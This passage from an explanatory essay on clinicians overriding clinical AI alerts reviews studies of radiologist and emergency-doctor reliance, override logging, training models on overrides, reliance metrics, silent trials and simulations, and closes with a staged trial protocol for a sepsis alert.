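Clinicians who often see false alarms can come to use a tool mainly for confirmation. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely with software that marks suspected bleeding in the brain.

| Statement | Agreed |
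|---|---|
| I trust the AI when it agrees with me | 51% |
| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 3% |
| False alerts are infrequent enough to be acceptable | 18% |
| The AI makes me less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift | 35% |
| Frequent false alerts make me second-guess my decisions | 31% |
| I feel legally vulnerable if I override the AI | 32% |

Only two radiologists trusted the AI when it contradicted them, but 23 thought it made them less likely to overlook a bleed. The AI can prevent a missed bleed only if it sometimes changes a radiologist's mind. Some radiologists presumably look at a scan again because of a warning they don't trust, and that second look may be enough to prevent a miss.

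False alarms also affected some radiologists' confidence in themselves, and respondents mentioned extra consultations with colleagues. Many radiologists attributed the false alerts to harmless calcium deposits and image artefacts. A radiologist who recognises these patterns can dismiss such alerts quickly without distrusting the tool on other scans. Because the survey took place only once, it can't show that false alarms lowered trust. Radiologists who disliked the software from the start may remember more of its mistakes.

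For *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) held 43 interviews in a Brisbane hospital department before, during and after it introduced an AI for chest scans. Four radiologists had tried the tool beforehand and reported good experiences. By the researchers' count, staff described 3.5 barriers per interview before the introduction, 6.1 during it and 4.6 in the following year. The number of helpful factors rose from 1.1 to 1.8 per interview, partly because some clinicians had started to use the AI as a second safety check.

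This looks like a difficult start followed by a partial recovery, but only nine people gave more than one interview, so comparing the phases mostly means comparing different staff. Inconsistent performance and uncertainty about legal responsibility still limited trust a year later.

Clinicians can also stop using a tool that rarely makes mistakes. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial, published in Nature Medicine, of SHAKED, an emergency department assistant. The trial covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one of which had the assistant. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use fell from 68% to 30% over the study. The odds that a doctor would open the software fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for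 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

Yesil blames the fall on tiredness during shifts. That may explain the hourly decline, but every shift starts afresh, so it doesn't explain why use fell over four weeks unless the mix of shifts changed. Perhaps the novelty wore off, or doctors found that the assistant saved them little. Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units. The odds of doctors using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that they still valued it for certain decisions. The trial measured only use, so it can't show whether trust fell too.

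A sepsis alert appears even if the doctor hasn't opened anything, so the effect of tiredness would be faster dismissals late in a shift. A hospital can check for this in its override log if the log records times.

### What an override record should hold

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detailed record for each piece of AI advice. It contains the patient's state, the advice, who the clinician was, whether they accepted, modified or rejected the advice, what they did, how the patient's care was paid for, and the later outcome. The clinician's reason for the decision is also worth recording. For a sepsis alert, the core of the record might look like this:

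| Item | Example | What it helps the hospital find out |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's state | Pulse 118, no fever, first day after surgery | What the clinician could have known at the time |
| Advice | Score of 7, threshold of 6, model version | Whether errors cluster near the threshold or follow an update |
| Action | Ordered a blood test, withheld antibiotics | Whether the clinician rejected all of the advice or part of it |
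| Reason | Fast pulse explained by pain | What the model lacks or misreads |
| Outcome | No sepsis within 48 hours | Whether the override was right |

The software should save the patient's state when the alert appears, because a reviewer who opens the chart a week later will see results that the clinician didn't have and may judge the override unfairly.

Override records can help a hospital set alert thresholds. Suppose staff overrode 300 alerts, and 200 of them had scores just above the threshold. If only two of those 200 patients had sepsis, the hospital might raise the threshold. It would first have to check the alerts with similar scores that staff accepted, since those would disappear too. The hospital can't tell from these records whether a threshold is too high, because they don't include patients who never triggered an alert. It has to search separately for sepsis cases that had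 no alert.

It may be reasonable to retire an alert if staff nearly always override it, reviewers agree with their decisions, and the patients come to no harm. Frequent overrides alone don't justify retiring an alert, as the kidney alerts described earlier showed.

A sudden change in the override rate can also reveal a failing model. If a ward gets 100 alerts a week and usually overrides 75% of them, chance alone will seldom move the rate by more than about nine percentage points. A jump to 90%, with many staff giving "wrong blood result" as the reason, suggests a fault in the data feed. But a model that starts missing patients may send fewer alerts and get fewer overrides, which would make the log look better even though the model had become less accurate.

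### Training a model on overrides

Singh and colleagues, who work for the health company Altitude, want to go further and train clinical AI on its overrides. Chatbot developers already ask people which of two answers is better and train the model to produce the kind they prefer. An override provides a similar comparison, because the clinician has seen the AI's advice and chosen something else. A modification can be even more informative, since it also shows that the advice was nearly right.

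Not every override means that the advice was wrong, so the proposal sorts them into five types:

- The clinician knows something that the system doesn't, so it needs more data.
- The clinician has the same information but judges it differently, so the system should reconsider the value of its advice.
- The clinician agrees but lacks the time, staff or tools to act, so training should ignore the override.
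- A local protocol takes priority, so the system should learn the protocol.
- The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to follow the advice, so the clinician needs support.

In an example from Singh and colleagues, an AI advises primary care clinicians to start a recommended heart failure drug, but 35 of 50 refer the patient to a cardiologist because they aren't confident about starting it themselves. A model that counted every response equally would learn to stop giving good advice, a problem the paper calls suppression bias.

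The proposed remedy is to give more weight to skilled clinicians' choices. The probability that a clinician prefers their own action a′ to the recommendation r is σ(β × [R(a′) − R(r)]), where R is the value of an action and σ converts the result to a probability. β rises with the clinician's estimated skill. If the clinician's action is better by one unit, a clinician with β = 3 will choose it 95% of the time, and one with β = 0.5 will choose it 62% of the time. The skilled clinician's choice is therefore stronger evidence of which action is better.

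Giving skilled clinicians more weight preserves the heart drug advice only if the extra weight is large enough. Suppose, for simplicity, that the 15 clinicians who accept the advice are the skilled ones. If each counts three times as much as the others, they outweigh the other 35 by 45 to 35. If each counts one and a half times as much, their total is only 22.5 against 35, and the model still learns to drop good advice.

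The skill estimates are also partly circular. The system rates a clinician as skilled in an area of care when its model of good decisions predicts what that clinician does. A clinician who keeps spotting a real fault in the model could therefore get a low rating, which would give their corrections less weight, while one who accepts every suggestion could look skilled. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and would reject a trained model if its preferred actions were associated with worse patient outcomes.

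They also point out that once a model stops giving a piece of advice, nobody can override it, so the model can't learn that dropping it was a mistake. They suggest occasionally showing low-rated advice again and comparing the system with guidelines.

Sorting overrides by type is difficult too, because the system has to infer the type from patterns, and a click made out of habit looks the same as a considered one. None of the types covers fear, which can distort acceptances as well as overrides. If a radiologist follows the AI to avoid a lawsuit, the system would count that as evidence that its advice was good. Having doctors type a reason at the time would help, but a hurried doctor may not give the real one.

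Another objection is that the proposal makes the value of an action depend partly on how care is paid for, so two patients with the same illness could get different advice because they have different insurance. Singh and colleagues argue for training under contracts that reward good outcomes. This would reduce the conflict, but some would remain if the contract left out something that mattered to patients.

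The proposal is meant for chronic illness, where the same clinician may respond to hundreds of recommendations a week and see the results over months. With sepsis alerts, clinicians make fewer repeated decisions and must treat patients quickly. Singh and colleagues say validation is under way, but their paper includes no results on whether training on overrides improves advice.

### When a prevented harm looks like a false alarm

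Treatment changes the outcomes used to judge whether an override was right. Suppose a tool sends 100 alerts, and 40 of the patients would deteriorate without treatment. Staff choose well, acting on 50 alerts that include 30 of those 40 patients. Treatment prevents deterioration in 20 of the 30.

| | Staff acted | Staff overrode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Would deteriorate without treatment | 30 | 10 | 40 |
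| Saved by treatment | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Deterioration in the record | 10 | 10 | 20 |

In the record, only 20% of the alerts appear correct, although 40% were. Acting on an alert also looks pointless, because 20% of patients deteriorated both when staff acted and when they didn't. But 30 of the 50 treated patients (60%) would have deteriorated without treatment. More effective treatment would make the alerts look even less accurate. If it had saved all 30, only 10% of the alerts would appear correct.

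A hospital that trusted these figures might stop using the alert. A model trained on them could learn that patients similar to the 20 who were saved are at low risk, and stop warning about them. If staff relied on the warnings, some of these similar patients would then go untreated.

This problem is smaller when the outcome doesn't depend on treatment. For example, acting on a warning doesn't change whether a brain scan showed a bleed. It is also easier to tell whether an alert was right if staff overrode it and nobody treated the patient later than if staff accepted it. But overridden alerts come from patients whom staff thought were well, so their accuracy may not match that of other alerts.

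Singh and colleagues accept that outcomes need causal analysis, and name methods such as matching treated patients with similar untreated ones. These methods can account for recorded differences, such as age or blood pressure, but they fail if staff treated patients because of something nobody wrote down, such as mottled skin. A more reliable approach is to hide the alert for a random share of patients, give them usual care and track their outcomes. This is easiest to justify before anyone relies on the tool, or for scores near the threshold, where the benefit of a warning is uncertain.

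### When managers use the log to judge staff

An override log becomes less accurate if staff fear what managers will do with it. Suppose 80 of 100 alerts are false and staff override exactly those 80. If managers start questioning people with high override rates, staff might click "accept" on 30 of the false alerts without acting on them. The recorded override rate would fall from 80% to 50%. The hospital might conclude that trust had improved, and a model trained on the log would be trained on 30 false alarms labelled as correct.

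Some surveyed nurses changed the timing of their notes to avoid negative flags, so it is realistic to worry that clinicians will accept alerts without acting on them to keep overrides off their records. Hospitals can detect some of these cases by comparing each click with the orders and examinations that followed. They can also reduce the motive by removing names before anyone uses the log to adjust the tool, and by investigating a named clinician only when there is separate evidence of poor care. The proposed Right to Override Act would restrict the sharing of identifiable override data for similar reasons.

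Removing names is harder under the proposal by Singh and colleagues, because the system needs a record of who made each decision to estimate that person's skill. Singh and colleagues also envisage more detailed estimates for supervisors. If clinicians knew that disagreeing with the AI could lower their rating, they would have a reason to agree with it more often, and the model would then learn from decisions made out of caution.

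## Testing whether clinicians rely on a tool appropriately

A hospital that measures only how often staff agree with an AI will think the tool is a success even if staff are agreeing to protect their ratings. Measuring the accuracy of their decisions is better, but staff can be accurate in most cases and still habitually accept the AI's advice when it is wrong.

### Why accuracy and agreement are not enough

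Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 80. Clinicians follow it in 72 of those 80 cases and in 12 of the 20 where it is wrong, so agreement is 84%. Appropriate reliance is 80%, because they follow right advice 72 times and reject wrong advice 8 times. The clinicians follow 60% of the wrong advice even though both figures are high.

Clinicians who behaved very differently could get the same score for appropriate reliance.

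| Clinicians | Right advice followed, of 80 | Wrong advice followed, of 20 | Agreement | Appropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those in the example | 72 | 12 | 84% | 80% |
| Those who copy the AI every time | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Those who reject it readily | 60 | 0 | 60% | 80% |

With yes-or-no advice, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one, so all three groups also make the right decision in 80% of cases. Clinicians who copy everything need a way to catch errors, while those who reject advice readily need a reason to accept more of it, so a test should separately report the share of right advice followed and the share of wrong advice followed. The gap between these shares is 30 percentage points in the example and zero for clinicians who copy everything.

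Neither share shows whether the AI changed anyone's mind, because clinicians may already have known the answer in most of the 72 cases where they followed correct advice.

### Coding each case by three answers

Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance* (2026), deal with this by classifying cases much as Roser and colleagues did for the endoscopists. They give each case a three-digit code that marks the first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer as right (1) or wrong (0). The table applies the code to the worked example, with an invented split of first answers.

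| Code | What happened | Cases | Counts as appropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Both were right, and the clinician kept the answer | 60 | Only if confidence rose |
| 110 | Both were right, but the clinician switched to a wrong answer | 0 | No |
| 101 | The clinician kept a right answer despite wrong advice | 8 | Yes |
| 100 | The clinician gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one (misuse) | 6 | No |
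| 011 | The clinician gave up a wrong answer for the AI's right one | 12 | Yes |
| 010 | The clinician kept a wrong answer despite right advice (disuse) | 8 | No |
| 001 | Both were wrong, but the clinician then found the right answer | 0 | Yes |
| 000 | Both were wrong, and so was the final answer | 6 | Only if confidence fell |

The paper's formula adds up the cases that count and divides by the total number of cases, N:

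Appropriate reliance = (N011 + N101 + N001 + N000↓ + N111↑) / N

N011 is the number of cases with code 011, and the arrows mark a fall or rise in the clinician's confidence. Deference is the share of disagreements in which the clinician switched to the AI's answer, or (N100 + N011) / (N100 + N101 + N010 + N011). In the example, the clinician switched in 18 of 34 disagreements, or 53%. Of those switches, 12 were corrections and 6 were new mistakes, so deference is neither good nor bad in itself.

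The same decisions could score anything from 20% to 86% depending only on how clinicians' confidence changed. If it rose in 20 of the 60 cases coded 111 and fell in 2 of the 6 coded 000, appropriate reliance would be 42%, compared with 80% under the simpler definition. The confidence rule keeps clinicians from getting credit for cases in which the AI had no effect. But it also denies credit to clinicians who were already certain of a right answer, because their confidence can't rise.

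Cabitza and colleagues applied the formula to six studies with more than 300 medical professionals, who read knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and endoscopy videos. The AI was simulated, and in most of the studies it was right about 80% of the time. Pooled deference was 28%. Appropriate reliance was also 28%, which the researchers class as "poor". Because of the confidence rule, clinicians did not necessarily mishandle the other 72% of cases, and their accuracy rose by a few percentage points.

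Judging by the paper's odds ratios, clinicians switched to the AI's answer in roughly a third of disagreements when the AI was right and a sixth when it was wrong. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that disuse is a bigger obstacle than automation bias. That fits their data, but everyone in these studies had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which probably made them more likely to defend it. A sepsis alert often reaches a nurse who has not considered sepsis, so she has no first answer to code unless the hospital asks for one in advance.

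### Silent trials

A silent trial shows whether a model works on the hospital's own patients before clinicians see its predictions. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants have a blocked kidney. Its area under the curve fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than chance, when the researchers ran it on new patients. The new data differed in the infants' ages, which kidney was blocked and the image format. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the area under the curve recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91. If clinicians had seen the early predictions, they would have been right to override them, but researchers who counted overrides might have blamed algorithm aversion.

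A silent trial of a sepsis alert can supply the first two digits of the code. For each hidden alert, the hospital can check whether staff already suspected sepsis, for example by looking for a blood culture order. If 25 of 100 hidden alerts are correct and staff had already acted on 20 of those patients, the alert could have helped at most five. The same comparison shows how far the AI's errors overlap with the staff's, and therefore how useful the AI would be as a second opinion.

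The third digit is missing because nobody sees the alert. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* notes that hiding the tool's output removed the risk of automation bias. Hiding it also made it impossible to measure that bias or to find out whether radiologists would check the output before acting on it.

Many silent trials omit evidence they could collect. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent evaluations published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the area under the curve, but far fewer compared the outputs with what on-site clinicians determined about the patients. No formal guidelines exist for these trials, a gap that Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes as concerning.

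A silent test also needs enough cases of the outcome being predicted. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a silent test at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London of a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay. The test covered 1,052 admissions over six months, which is ample for length of stay because every admission has one. But if the outcome were sepsis and it occurred in 4% of those admissions, there would be only 42 cases, and a measured sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

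### Simulations with planted errors

In a simulation, clinicians judge cases with known answers, and the researchers plant some wrong AI advice. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a clinician who judges 20 cases will see about one mistake that wasn't planted, which is too few to study. Planting six or eight gives the researchers enough, but clinicians who see so many errors may become warier than they would be at work.

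Researchers also need to vary which cases come with wrong advice. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, the AI gave 18 correct and 6 incorrect recommendations on chest X-rays, but the incorrect ones always accompanied the same images. If participants did worse on those six, the images may have been harder to read, a weakness the paper acknowledges. Giving half of the participants right advice on an image and the other half wrong advice would separate the effect of the advice from the difficulty of the image.

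Simulations can test override rights, verification steps and second opinions. Researchers can ask some participants to give a reason for each override, show others extra examination findings, or vary whether a colleague knows what the AI advised. Qazi and colleagues ran trials of this kind, using planted errors to test a traffic-light warning. But a simulation has no patient to examine, no charge nurse insisting on fluids and no risk of a lawsuit, so good results may not carry over to a busy ward.

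Some simulations replace the clinicians as well. In *SimClinician*, Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025) describe a platform where software plays the psychologist. Using data from 276 clinical interviews, an AI estimates how severe each person's depression and post-traumatic stress are. The simulated psychologist then accepts, raises or lowers the estimate, or postpones the decision. The researchers ran 10,000 simulated cases for each of 48 combinations of screen design, time limit, override control and the psychologist's general attitude.

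In the simulation, requiring an extra click to override raised acceptance by 22.9 percentage points, but this result follows from a rule in the program. The simulated psychologist picks an action at random according to set probabilities. If it picks an override whose probability is below a "friction" threshold, the program changes it to an acceptance, so the extra click could never have reduced acceptance. Real psychologists might click through without thinking, or get annoyed and stop using the tool.

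Cenacchi and colleagues call the extra click a "calibrated guardrail" that improves safety, but their results don't support this. They planted no wrong advice, and they counted acceptances without reporting whether the accepted estimates were right. In the worked example, clinicians overrode the AI 16 times, 8 times rightly and 8 times wrongly. If an extra click turned half of each kind of override into acceptances, agreement would rise from 84% to 92% and appropriate reliance would stay at 80%, but clinicians would follow 80% of the wrong advice instead of 60%.

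The platform is better suited to testing the software. It can reveal a broken button, or a log that fails to record overrides, before any clinician uses the software. Cenacchi and colleagues accept that their simulated psychologists are much simpler than real ones, and recommend small pilots with clinicians to adjust the simulated ones.

### Early live use

Next, a small number of staff use the tool on real patients. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting such studies that was developed with 151 experts from 18 countries. Under the guideline, researchers should report how they trained users, how often users agreed with the system, why users departed from its advice and whether it changed their minds. They should also describe errors and any harm to patients.

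Early live use can show whether the procedures are workable. An observer can see whether nurses have time for a bedside check, whether anyone answers when they call for a second opinion, and whether staff know that they may override the alert. The hospital can then shorten the check or change who takes the calls. DECIDE-AI recommends that researchers report what they changed in the system and when, since results from before a change may not apply afterwards.

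These studies are too small to establish safety. If none of 100 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be about 3%. The guideline also makes comparison groups optional, so researchers can follow it without showing that the tool improved any decisions. Because the guideline governs reporting, a study can comply without examining how users learned, as long as it says so and explains why.

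### Randomised use

A randomised trial can show what effect a procedure has. If every ward gets the same alert but only half, chosen at random, require a bedside check, any difference beyond chance comes from the check. A trial that compares the alert with no alert tests the model, the training and the procedures together.

Researchers can randomise patients or whole wards. If they randomise patients, a nurse who does the check for one patient may, out of habit, also do it for patients not assigned to it, which hides the effect. Randomising wards reduces this problem but takes more patients, because patients on the same ward tend to be similar. In *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System (CDSS)*, Chen, Wilson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 106 randomised trials from before mid-2022, 55 of which randomised groups.

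Only 14 of those trials looked at alert fatigue, and six mentioned which other decision support tools staff already used. Success on the main measure was reported in 61% of the trials, but fewer than half of all the trials included a clinical outcome. In Han, Acosta and colleagues' *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, 70 of 86 trials of AI had positive main results. A trial that counts responses to an alert can easily succeed, as happened with the suicide-risk pop-up at Vanderbilt.

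Randomised trials measure average effects, so researchers have to review individual cases to find out which overrides were right. Under CONSORT-AI, the reporting standard for randomised trials of AI, researchers should describe how people and the AI interacted and analyse errors, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*.

Most hospitals will have no trial to consult when they buy a tool. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports a study in which researchers could link only 2.5% of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices to a registered prospective trial. Only three of the devices had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

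### Continued monitoring

The model, the staff and the patients keep changing after a trial ends. Only 3 of the 106 trials that Chen and colleagues reviewed reported monitoring the system's performance while it was in use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a more recent review, also found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models.

Monitoring can show whether a procedure has become a formality. If bedside checks took eight minutes in the first month and take one minute a year later, nurses may have become more efficient, or they may have stopped examining the patient. Second opinions may also have become a formality if the second clinician used to agree with the first in 70% of calls and now agrees in 98%.

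Once every ward has the alert, monitoring can't show whether patients are still better off with it. A hospital can get some of that evidence by repeating earlier stages, running each new version silently beside the old one and giving staff a new set of planted errors every year.

### Trust questionnaires and measured behaviour

Vasey and colleagues considered asking researchers to report users' trust, but decided against it because there was no accepted way to measure trust in clinical AI. Most researchers who study it use questionnaires. These can reveal motives that can't be seen from behaviour alone, such as when a clinician follows an alert only because of hospital policy.

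Questionnaires are a poor guide to what people do. The endoscopists, for example, rated the AI as fairly trustworthy but usually kept their own answers. Measuring behaviour avoids this problem if it includes what staff did for the patient as well as what they clicked.

The two methods would be easier to compare if researchers asked a question with a checkable answer, such as "How likely is this alert to be right?" Suppose a quarter of the alerts are right. Nurses whose estimates average 60% trust the tool too much, and those whose estimates average 5% trust it too little. A nurse who answers 25% every time is right on average but can't tell a good alert from a bad one. A nurse who answers 5% and still calls the doctor every time is probably following a rule.

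### Trust as a set of testable promises

Kelly's proposal for a contract between an AI system and its users could make such tests routine. The contract contains three promises, each with evidence and a consequence if the tool fails to meet it.

| Promise | Evidence | Breach | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability: the stated probabilities match what happens | Accuracy and calibration error | The figures move materially away from those at deployment | Recalibrate or retrain, find the cause, possibly suspend |
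| Scope and equity: the tool works for each relevant group | The same figures for each group | A group's figures move materially | Analyse the group, recalibrate, exclude it from the stated use, possibly suspend |
| Shift and uncertainty: the tool signals when a case is unfamiliar | Uncertainty scores and the share of cases on which it gives no advice | These move materially | Retrain, verify again, update the documentation, possibly suspend |

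The vendor supplies the evidence, and the hospital's governance staff and safety officer verify it once a year and whenever the model or the mix of patients changes. The contract doesn't settle legal liability.

Calibration error measures the gap between predicted and actual risk. If a tool gives 100 patients a 30% risk of sepsis and 20 of them develop it, the gap is 10 percentage points. The overall calibration error averages these gaps across all levels of risk. It was 4.1% in Kelly's mental health prototype. To handle unfamiliar cases, Kelly suggests that the tool withhold its advice when its uncertainty is higher than in 95% of the cases used to validate it. This should happen about 5% of the time with patients similar to those in the validation cases, so a rise to 12% would suggest that something had changed.

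Kelly leaves hospitals to decide what counts as a material change, because few of these measures have accepted limits. His example is a statistically significant rise in calibration error. By that test, a large hospital would flag tiny changes, while a small one might miss a serious change. A fixed limit, such as a rise of five percentage points, would hold both to the same standard.

All the evidence in the table concerns the model, so every promise could be kept while nurses accepted wrong alerts without checking them. A hospital could add its own promises about the procedures, for instance that nobody will be penalized for a reasonable override. The evidence would be an anonymous survey and a review of disciplinary cases, which the safety officer and a nurses' representative would verify. If the hospital broke this promise, it would have to withdraw the penalty and stop managers from seeing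 individual override records.

### A protocol for one sepsis alert

A hospital could combine these stages to test the sepsis alert from the earlier worked example, which flags 128 of every 1,000 patients, 32 of them correctly. The protocol below is for 24 adult wards that each treat 1,000 patients a year. Its limits are illustrative, and a hospital would set its own before seeing any results.

The alert first runs silently for three months. This period covers about 6,000 patients, enough to measure the share of correct alerts to within three percentage points and the sensitivity to within five. The hospital continues only if at least 20% of alerts are correct, sensitivity is at least 70%, and at least 20% of the correct alerts come before staff suspect sepsis.

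Next, 40 nurses and doctors each judge 20 written cases. The tool is wrong in eight of them, with four false alarms and four missed cases, and which cases contain the errors varies between participants. To pass, staff must follow wrong advice less than half as often as right advice. The clinicians in the example of 100 cases would fail, because they followed wrong advice 60% of the time and right advice 90% of the time. The hospital would then have to change the screen, the training or the check and repeat the test.

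Two other wards then use the alert for eight weeks while an observer times the checks and phone calls. After that, the hospital randomly assigns the 24 wards to four groups of six for a year.

| Group | What staff do |
|---|---|
| Hidden alert | Give usual care while the software records alerts without showing them |
| Alert only | See the alert and may override it with one click |
| Alert and check | Also examine the patient within 15 minutes for signs the tool has no data on |
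| Alert, check and second opinion | Also phone a doctor on another ward if they still disagree with the alert |

Each group has one more step than the group before, so comparing neighbouring groups shows the effect of that step. The doctor who gives the second opinion hears about the patient before learning what the alert or the first clinician concluded. Staff in every group have the same training and a written right to override the alert.

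Nurses on all wards record whether they suspect sepsis each time they take vital signs, and their answer supplies the first digit of the code. This may make them more alert to sepsis, but any such effect would occur in every group. Two doctors who don't know a patient's group later decide whether the patient had sepsis and when it began. They review everyone the tool flagged and anyone else who received antibiotics, went to intensive care or died.

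| What the hospital wants to know | Measure |
|---|---|
| Whether patients with sepsis get prompt treatment | Share who receive antibiotics within three hours of onset (main measure) |
| Whether other patients get needless treatment | Share of patients without sepsis who receive antibiotics (main measure) |
| Whether staff rely on the alert appropriately | Shares of right and wrong alerts followed, judged by what staff did for the patient |
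| Whether the alert changes minds for the better | Numbers of 011 and 100 cases |
| Whether the check adds information | Sepsis rate among flagged patients with and without the bedside signs |
| Whether second opinions help | Changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong after a call |
| Whether staff feel free to disagree | Anonymous survey every three months |
| What the procedure costs | Staff minutes for each correct alert |

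Each group would include about 240 patients with sepsis. If patients on the same ward resemble each other only slightly, the trial could detect a difference of roughly 16 percentage points in prompt treatment. It could not show whether the alert saves lives, because it would probably miss a difference in deaths between 20% of patients with sepsis in one group and 15% in another.

The stopping rules have to cover harm that the main measures could overlook, like the delayed treatment in the warfarin trial.

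| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| The alert shows another patient's data or fails to appear | Hide it on every ward until engineers have fixed it |
| Reviewers attribute a death or serious injury to one of the steps | Pause that step while an independent committee investigates |
| At six months, a group treats sepsis later than the hidden-alert group, with less than a 1 in 1,000 probability of so large a gap by chance | End that group's procedure |
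| At six months, equally strong evidence shows that a group treats sepsis sooner, without more needless antibiotics | Offer that group's procedure to every ward |
| Fewer than 15% of alerts on the hidden-alert wards are correct over three months | Hide the alert on every ward and look for the cause |
| More than one in five second-opinion calls go unanswered for 15 minutes in any month | Drop the requirement to call until enough doctors are available |

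The rule about correct alerts uses only the hidden-alert wards, because on other wards an alert that led to prompt treatment and saved the patient could look like a false alarm. If the true share of correct alerts were still 25%, chance alone would trigger this rule less than once in 1,000 three-month periods. No rule uses the override rate, which is a poor guide to whether staff were right.

At the end of the year, the hospital keeps the bedside check and the second opinion only if each reduces needless antibiotics without delaying treatment for sepsis. The hospital should switch off the alert if patients with sepsis received antibiotics just as promptly on the wards where it stayed hidden.
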